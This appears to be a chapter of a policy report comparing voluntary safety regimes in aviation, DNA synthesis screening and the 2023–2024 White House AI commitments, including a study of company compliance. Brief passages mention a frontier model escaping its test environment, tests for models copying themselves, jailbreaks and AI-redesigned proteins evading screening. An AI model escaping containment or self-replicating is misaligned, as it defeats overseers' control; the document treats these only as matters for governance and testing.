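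Pilots who file reports also get a benefit that other pilots don't. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. Pilots often file for this reason, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

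The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names still on them, and informs the FAA of both. The waiver also excludes deliberate violations and incidents that show a pilot isn't competent to fly.

A separate FAA programme, in which airlines disclose their own violations directly to the agency, shows why it helps to have someone other than the regulator receive the reports. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that 46 of its aircraft had missed a compulsory inspection for cracks. The FAA inspector in charge of Southwest's maintenance, who should have grounded the aircraft, accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying them. Sabatini (2008), in *Aviation Safety Issues*, told the Senate that Southwest made 1,451 illegal flights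 and that six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chooses remedies

ASRS collects reports but doesn't decide which dangers to fix first. Since 1997 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has done that for US airlines. In the 30 months before CAST was founded, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, and the industry feared losing the public's trust. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

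Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), described its work in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST's members include airlines, aircraft and engine makers, unions of pilots and controllers, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department. It has two chairs, one from government and one from industry. Each member sends an official senior enough to commit the organisation to specific actions, and CAST may not share a member's sensitive data without permission. Participation is voluntary, but members expect one another to support the team's decisions once they are made.

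To rank the causes of accidents, the team looks at how many of the people aboard died. An accident that kills everyone counts as one full planeload, and an accident that kills half counts as 0.5. Adding these up and dividing by the number of flights gives the fatality risk:

$$R = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of people who died in accident $i$, $n_i$ is the number aboard, and $F$ is the total number of flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a presentation on its website, gives the results for 1987 to 2000. US airlines had 62 fatal accidents, equivalent to losing 43.9 full planeloads, in about 118 million flights, so the risk of death was about one in 2.7 million per flight. Two causes accounted for about 80% of this risk: loss of control in flight, and crews flying working aircraft into the ground. Three fatal accidents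 in turbulence together came to only 0.03 of a planeload.

For each major cause, one group of experts reconstructs past accidents and lists what might have prevented them. The group that studied flights into the ground used ten well-documented accidents from several countries and listed 106 possible remedies. A second group then asks whether each remedy would work, whether anyone can pay for it, and whether it can be in place soon enough without lengthy rule-making. A standing team of analysts estimates how much risk each remaining project would remove and compares that with the cost. By October 2007, CAST had developed 65 projects and completed 40. CAST itself estimated the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at over $670 million a year.

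According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the agency's inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks CAST identified, and can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. The shared data can also reveal problems with a remedy. Airline reports showed that terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are too close to the ground, sometimes went off when there was no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore them. CAST recommended two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

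### What the 83% fall measures

Fatality risk fell 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to the same FAA article. Other figures for roughly the same improvement differ because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Fall in the rate of fatal accidents | September 1997 to September 2007 |
| 73% | CAST's estimate of the risk its projects had removed | To the end of fiscal 2007 |
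| 83% | Fall in fatality risk, measured in planeloads per flight | 1998 to 2008 |
| 95% | Fall in deaths per 100 million passengers | The 20 years to 2018 |

The 65% figure comes from Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007). The 73% figure is a model's output, so it isn't independent evidence that the projects worked.

The 83% figure uses the formula above, but the FAA's article doesn't give the two rates compared or specify whether they are multi-year averages. Averaging matters because fatal crashes are now so rare. From 1987 to 2000, US airlines lost about 3.1 planeloads a year. With the same number of flights, an 83% fall would leave about half a planeload a year, so one crash that killed everyone aboard would equal about two years of typical losses. The improvement did last. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto*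 (2023) records 13.9 planeloads over 23 years, or 0.6 a year.

CAST was not responsible for all of this progress. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. In 2000 it made terrain warning systems compulsory for airliners, so a binding rule accounts for part of the drop in flights into the ground. Sabatini told the Senate that safety had already been improving by a third or more every decade for at least 70 years. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death fell by about half between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Because the industry founded CAST after an unusually bad run of accidents, the numbers would probably have improved somewhat even without any action.

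A similar committee for private and other non-airline flying has had much less success. Flying magazine reported that the fatal accident rate for these flights had barely changed in over a decade, and that the committee's safety programmes mostly reached pilots who were already careful. An airline can order all its pilots to follow a new procedure, but nobody can order the owners of private planes to do so.

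Outsiders can't easily check which airlines have adopted CAST's remedies. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST) and Aerospace* (2025) would keep that information secret indefinitely, along with the safety problems that companies report to a new national body above CAST. It makes exceptions for crimes, falsified records and reckless conduct. The FAA argues that companies would stop sharing information if it weren't protected. In spring 2026, Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team* reported that the final form of these protections was unsettled.

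### Incident reporting for AI

Aviation has inspired several efforts to report and record AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, is a shared record of failures like those used in aviation. It relies mainly on press reports, so it misses incidents that companies don't disclose. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to create an incident-reporting system. That year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. This would be close to the American aviation system, in which the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information.

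Copying ASRS itself would be harder. Pilots value its waiver because the government can take away their licences. Engineers at AI companies need no licence, and they have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. They would need protection against dismissal and lawsuits for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Reports about frontier AI would also be harder to anonymize. When NASA removes the names from a report about a missed altitude, the pilot could be any of thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a useful description of how a model escaped its test environment might identify the company, or even the team. The body that receives the reports could publish patterns across several companies instead of individual cases, but only if it received enough reports.

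### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate to qualified private individuals the inspections and tests it needs before certifying an aircraft. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, it gives this authority to a company, and selected employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules. Before the 2020 reforms, Boeing both chose and paid these employees.

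After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), notes that most aviation regulators delegate in this way. Delegation gives regulators expertise they couldn't easily hire, and manufacturers don't have to wait for a government engineer. The panel thought that extensive delegation needn't compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

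The FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX to Boeing. One FAA office had to both supervise Boeing's designated employees and make the decisions the agency had kept for itself.

### The decisions on the 737 MAX's software

In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the rules for modified aircraft, only the changed parts and the areas they affected needed a new assessment. The panel found that the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately cover how changes interact.

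The MAX had new engines, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct how the aircraft handled. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Boeing designed it for certain tight turns at high speed, but during flight testing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The panel said a "relatively benign" system became "much more aggressive". Boeing didn't update all the certification documents after the change.

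The safety case assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, a pilot would need one second to notice and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to be able to handle. These reaction times followed FAA guidance, but the panel found no studies supporting it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

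Boeing's probability calculation was also questionable. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, it multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in a thousand, to allow for how often the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions:

$$P_{\text{failure}} \times 10^{-3} \le 10^{-7}$$

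Under this calculation, the system could pass even if its own probability of failure was one in ten thousand. The panel said this wasn't the standard industry approach, and that the guidance Boeing had used was meant for choosing flight tests.

MCAS also relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the aircraft's nose to the oncoming air, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2021) later treated both features as safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because it had been removed from the draft crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed didn't fully understand the system.

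On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta. Its sensor had given a false reading, and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual but let the MAX keep flying. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX, an internal FAA analysis after the crash estimated that without a fix the fleet could have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed outside Addis Ababa in a similar way. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

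### Concealment, too few staff, or capture

The House committee found strong evidence that Boeing concealed information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In 2013 employees discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid that training, because it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the only employee to stand trial.

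The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the FAA a larger share of the blame. The agency knew something about MCAS, but the details had reached it in fragments, through groups that didn't talk to one another. Its Boeing office may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft. The panel believed that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger.

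Capture, in the strict sense of an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest, is harder to show in the case of MCAS. Concealment and thin staffing largely explain the flaw that led to the crashes. The evidence for capture is stronger in the FAA's wider relationship with Boeing. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's urging. The best known concerned the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's defences against lightning, not MCAS.

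Delegation made both problems worse. The House committee found several cases in which Boeing employees with FAA authority knew of a safety concern and didn't pass it on. The panel also heard of undue pressure on such employees. More FAA engineers would have helped, but they would still have depended on Boeing employees to tell them what to look at.

### Delegation since the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each employee that a large manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work to make interference harder, but that managers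 could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

By then the MAX had been in another accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and hadn't replaced the four bolts that held it in place. In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA because its inspections had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how workers removed parts and recorded the removals. The 2020 reforms had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, while this was a failure in how Boeing built a particular aircraft.

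In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident, far less than the price of one 737 MAX. It alleged that a Boeing employee with delegated authority had concluded that an aircraft didn't comply, and that a colleague had pressed the employee to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

The FAA nevertheless began to return some authority to Boeing that same month. It had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and for each 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA would now issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's broader delegated authority, which includes approving design work, for three years from June 2025. In January 2026 the FAA announced a reorganisation that includes a single safety oversight office and one risk-management strategy for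 the whole agency (FAA, 2026). This might reduce the fragmentation that had hidden MCAS, provided Boeing gives the office the relevant information.

### Why shared data and delegated approval create different incentives

Boeing belongs to CAST and was a member throughout the development of the MAX, so the same company and the same regulator took part in both arrangements.

A company that gives data to CAST usually has little to lose by being honest. The incident has already happened, the data stay confidential, and the company can go on flying or selling aircraft while the team looks for a remedy. It also gains from what others report, since a crash at one airline may make passengers avoid flying altogether. If one airline hides a problem, another may report it, because many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports.

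A manufacturer's employee who approves designs for the FAA can delay a delivery by raising a problem, and the manufacturer bears the cost. Passengers get most of the benefit but may never know about it. There may be nobody else to report the problem, because only the manufacturer knows an aircraft in detail before it enters service.

The two arrangements also differ in how much oversight the FAA loses when a company isn't honest. If an airline withholds a report from a voluntary system, the FAA still has its inspectors and its power to punish. When Boeing's designated employees kept quiet about MCAS, the FAA lost a check it relied on.

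A government would face the second problem if it let AI companies certify their own models, and it might face the same problem if it relied on licensed private auditors whom the companies chose and paid. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA be directly involved whenever a manufacturer uses a flight control surface in a new way. The FAA could still delegate much of its work under that rule, because most of a new aircraft resembles earlier ones. Developers of frontier AI often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a government following the same rule would have to do much more of the testing itself.

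## DNA synthesis: voluntary screening of orders

Biologists often order genes from companies that build the DNA from chemicals. The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check the sequence and the customer. No general US law requires these checks. The federal government first encouraged them through voluntary guidance, then made them a condition of its research grants. In November 2026 it announced that it would test suppliers and penalize buyers who break the rules.

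### Why careful suppliers lose business

A supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use. These checks are needed because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order viral DNA that the supplier should refuse to a stranger. AI companies have their own safeguards against helping people design dangerous DNA, but if those fail, a supplier can still refuse to make it.

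Software does most of the checking, but the rest is expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of the price. Gammack, who supplies synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue.

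A rival that skips the checks avoids these costs and may win the order. This free-riding does more damage here than in Dawson and Segerson's pollution example, where one firm could meet the target by making all the cuts itself. A careful DNA supplier can't make up for a careless one, because a customer it turns away can try another company.

### How suppliers agreed on a standard

Suppliers worried that a scandal at one company would hurt them all, and that Congress would respond with a badly written law. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2004 statute that had already alarmed suppliers. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine. In June 2006 The Guardian revealed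 that its reporter had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. Seven companies founded a consortium that summer to harmonise their checks and lobby for sensible rules, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 the industry disagreed about how thoroughly to screen orders. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts reviewed suspicious orders. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a fully automatic check that was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two companies had withdrawn it by September. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required expert review.

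The IGSC has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Members would not necessarily stop 80% of dangerous orders, because someone planning harm could look for a supplier outside the consortium. The estimate is also of little use for assessing shorter strands of DNA, which make up a growing part of the market, or benchtop machines that let laboratories print DNA themselves.

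*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The consortium reaches some places that national rules don't. BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, has joined and attests that it screens, although China has no national screening policy. But Gammack calls the arrangement largely an "honor system", in which companies agree on how to behave and ask one another to comply.

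### Guidance without a law

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC was founded. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was the first national guidance of its kind, according to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. HHS asked suppliers to verify their customers, compare orders with lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, and contact the FBI about concerns they couldn't resolve.

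Officials preferred guidance to a law because they could update it as the science changed and it didn't require a new regulatory apparatus. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argued for voluntary rules because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change.

The government was slow to update the guidance. It began a review in 2018, let it lapse, started again in 2020 and issued a new version, still voluntary, in 2023. HHS (2023) extended the recommendations to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA and RNA. It also covered any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, not just sequences from listed regulated organisms.

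In 2006, a federal advisory board had recommended the stronger option of tying research funding to the use of suppliers that followed common standards. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) found in 2015 that most suppliers complied with the voluntary guidance. It also thought that a funding condition would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded researchers made up a large share of their American customers.

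### Research grants in place of a licence

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI finally adopted the idea. The resulting policy, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), required anyone receiving federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders.

The government doesn't license DNA suppliers, so it can't threaten to withdraw a licence. But it does pay for much of the research that uses their products, and it can set terms for spending that money. A supplier has a financial reason to meet those terms if

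$$m \times F \ge C$$

where $F$ is the yearly sales to federally funded buyers that it would otherwise lose, $m$ is its profit margin on them and $C$ is the yearly cost of screening.

A hypothetical supplier makes a 10% profit on sales and would spend $300,000 a year on screening. If it sells $5 million worth of DNA a year to federally funded laboratories, refusing to screen would cost it $500,000 in profit, so it does better by screening. If it sells them only $2 million worth, refusing would cost it $200,000, so it does better by giving up those customers. The condition is therefore weakest for suppliers that sell mainly to private buyers.

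The terms attached to federal funding can still influence suppliers outside the United States, because a foreign company that wants federally funded customers has to meet them too. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases.

A government could likewise buy frontier AI only from developers that accept outside testing. The same limit would apply, since a developer that earns little from government contracts would lose little by refusing.

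### The replacement policy of November 2026

The first stage of the 2024 framework, in which suppliers would attest to their own compliance, was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order also called for stronger enforcement and for proposals to cover research without federal funding.

The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime suppliers had to prepare for rules that might disappear. On 2 October, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the old framework's stricter second stage would begin in 11 days, although the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance.

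The White House issued its new DNA screening policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, explains the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, using a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

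NIST will test the suppliers as well as their screening tools, so certification will no longer depend on a company's own claims. Because suppliers don't appoint NIST, it should be more independent than a checker they choose. But its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Wang (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, published in China Science Daily, that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time.

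The penalties apply to buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives a university a reason to watch what its laboratories buy. The False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, also covers compliance.

### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

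Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure doesn't measure what share of DNA orders falls outside the policy, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers and many of their orders have nothing to do with pathogens.

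A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but NTI notes that nothing requires this. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, and Gronvall considers them a continuing risk.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. California's Assembly Bill 1864, introduced in February 2026, would impose similar requirements in the state.

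Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory for every business that sells or manufactures synthetic DNA in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

The American bills have the kind of support Yandle described in his account of bootleggers and Baptists. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Major suppliers also want a law, and they would gain if careless rivals had to bear the same costs. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.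 Free screening software reduces that risk, but smaller suppliers still need staff to investigate suspicious orders.

### Does screening catch dangerous orders?

JCVI found that most suppliers complied, but this doesn't show how well their checks worked. A study published in Science in October 2025 tested the screening software more directly. Some protein sequences redesigned with AI could evade it in computer-based tests, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

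This result shows that a supplier can follow an agreed protocol and still miss something, and that companies can respond quickly to a problem. It doesn't measure what share of real dangerous orders suppliers catch. Mehta and Hopkins call NIST's work on measuring screening tools' capabilities encouraging, but even with a tool that does well in a test, screening can fail if an employee wrongly clears an order the tool has flagged.

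Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has separate 2030 goals for the adoption and effectiveness of screening (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still fail even if the industry met both goals, so Sentinel Bio wants to keep attackers from learning which ones. Publishing each supplier's results would help the public judge the system, but it would also identify the weak suppliers to attackers.

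### Preparation for a law, or a reason to delay one

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that Congress can now write into law what responsible companies already do voluntarily. Government policy has already borrowed from industry practice. In its 2009 protocol, the IGSC asked members to keep records for eight years, the same period as in the 2010 guidance and the 2026 policy. The 2023 guidance adopted the IGSC's concept of a "bona fide" customer, one with a demonstrably legitimate use for the material.

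Waiting to legislate may also have prevented a poor law. In 2010 a National Academies study found that scientists couldn't yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. A law passed then would probably have relied on lists of known organisms, and AI-designed sequences have since made such lists less adequate.

But the voluntary system may also have made it easier for the government to put off binding rules. The 2006 advisory board recommended both mandatory standards and the funding condition, and the first funding condition arrived 18 years later. Widespread compliance probably made the problem look less urgent, much as self-regulation weakens the case for legislation in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. The voluntary system can't explain the whole delay, because Congress has struggled to pass many kinds of laws, and some suppliers have asked it for binding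 screening rules.

The need to develop technical standards justifies the lack of a law better than it justifies the delay in setting a funding condition. An agency could have required grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the 2010 guidance, then tightened the terms later. By 2015, when JCVI found that most suppliers already complied, this condition would have required little change from them and put pressure on the rest.

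## The White House and Seoul commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would hold back any model whose risks they couldn't reduce to a tolerable level. No government appointed an inspector or created a penalty for breaking either set of promises. Outside researchers have since tried to work out which promises the companies kept, mostly from documents the companies chose to publish.

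### How the White House and the companies agreed on a text

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, the White House told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what they might accept. *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (Shivaram, 2023) reports that the seven companies that signed in July had spent ten weeks on the text with the White House. Some critics called the result toothless. Officials answered that it was what they could achieve in the time.

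Other critics objected to the companies' part in the drafting. In NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa said that technology leaders should take part in the conversation but not lead it. The political economist Victor Menaldo expected established firms to shape the rules to their own benefit. Yandle's bootleggers illustrate the same worry, but it applies more to any later law that copied the pledge's text, because the pledge placed no burden on start-ups that didn't sign it.

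The administration backed the commitments with an explicit threat of government action. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that it would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, and that it also needed legislation. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden likewise called for new laws, regulations and oversight. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Unlike a government in a traditional negotiated agreement, the administration was still seeking legislation, so the companies could hope for good publicity and some influence over later rules, but not an exemption from them.

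In July 2023, the companies agreed only to work towards sharing information about risks. That October, President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act that required the most powerful AI companies to give the government their safety test results (Fortune, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which removed the legal duty but left the voluntary commitments in place.

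Companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in three rounds, and those that did not sign faced no penalty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. That month, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Apple signed in July 2024.

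### What the companies promised the White House

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make a model do something dangerous;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees;
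4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and which uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth promise is fairly easy to check because the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Anyone can see whether a new model has a report, though a company can argue that the release wasn't significant. The seventh promise is harder to check because the commitments to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children" don't specify how much authority a safety team should have or which measures would protect children well enough.

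Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read literally, the text did not require a company to test a new model that only matched GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so a company behind the frontier had to apply the commitments whenever it improved on its own best model.

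The companies agreed to outside testing, but NPR found no clear plan for who the testers would be or how they would be selected, apart from an event at a hacking convention that August. The text of the commitments did not bar a company from choosing and paying its own testers.

### Evidence on whether the companies complied

A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the commitments were worded so vaguely that these programmes arguably still complied.

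Some shortfalls were clearer. The commitments specifically mention testing whether a model can copy itself, and Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to do this. Meta told Transformer that it tested whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own, an ability that could be an early sign of the same danger. OpenAI reportedly rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, but the commitments set no minimum time for testing, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke one.

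Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed the commitments much more fully. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every question, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

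OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The published paper gives the average score as 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract, while the preprint gives 52%.

The companies did very differently on different promises:

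| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

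Companies have commercial reasons to describe what their models can do. All 16 also earned the point for belonging to a forum by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for testing frontier AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to give the institute direct access to their models.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score of 66.7%. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, which must be an error, because even if the other five companies had all scored 66.7%, the average would be only 20.8%. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect. But Meta and Cohere, which do develop models, also scored zero.

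High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make neither got full credit. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9%.

### Why the scores measure disclosure

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. A company with an excellent but secret programme for catching disloyal employees could therefore score zero. Only the sixth of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct, and publishing details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

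The method can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. They also ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

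They defend the approach on several grounds. The companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency, so it is reasonable to expect public proof. Scoring companies only on their own documents is also fairer, because each can raise its score by publishing more. For each indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences.

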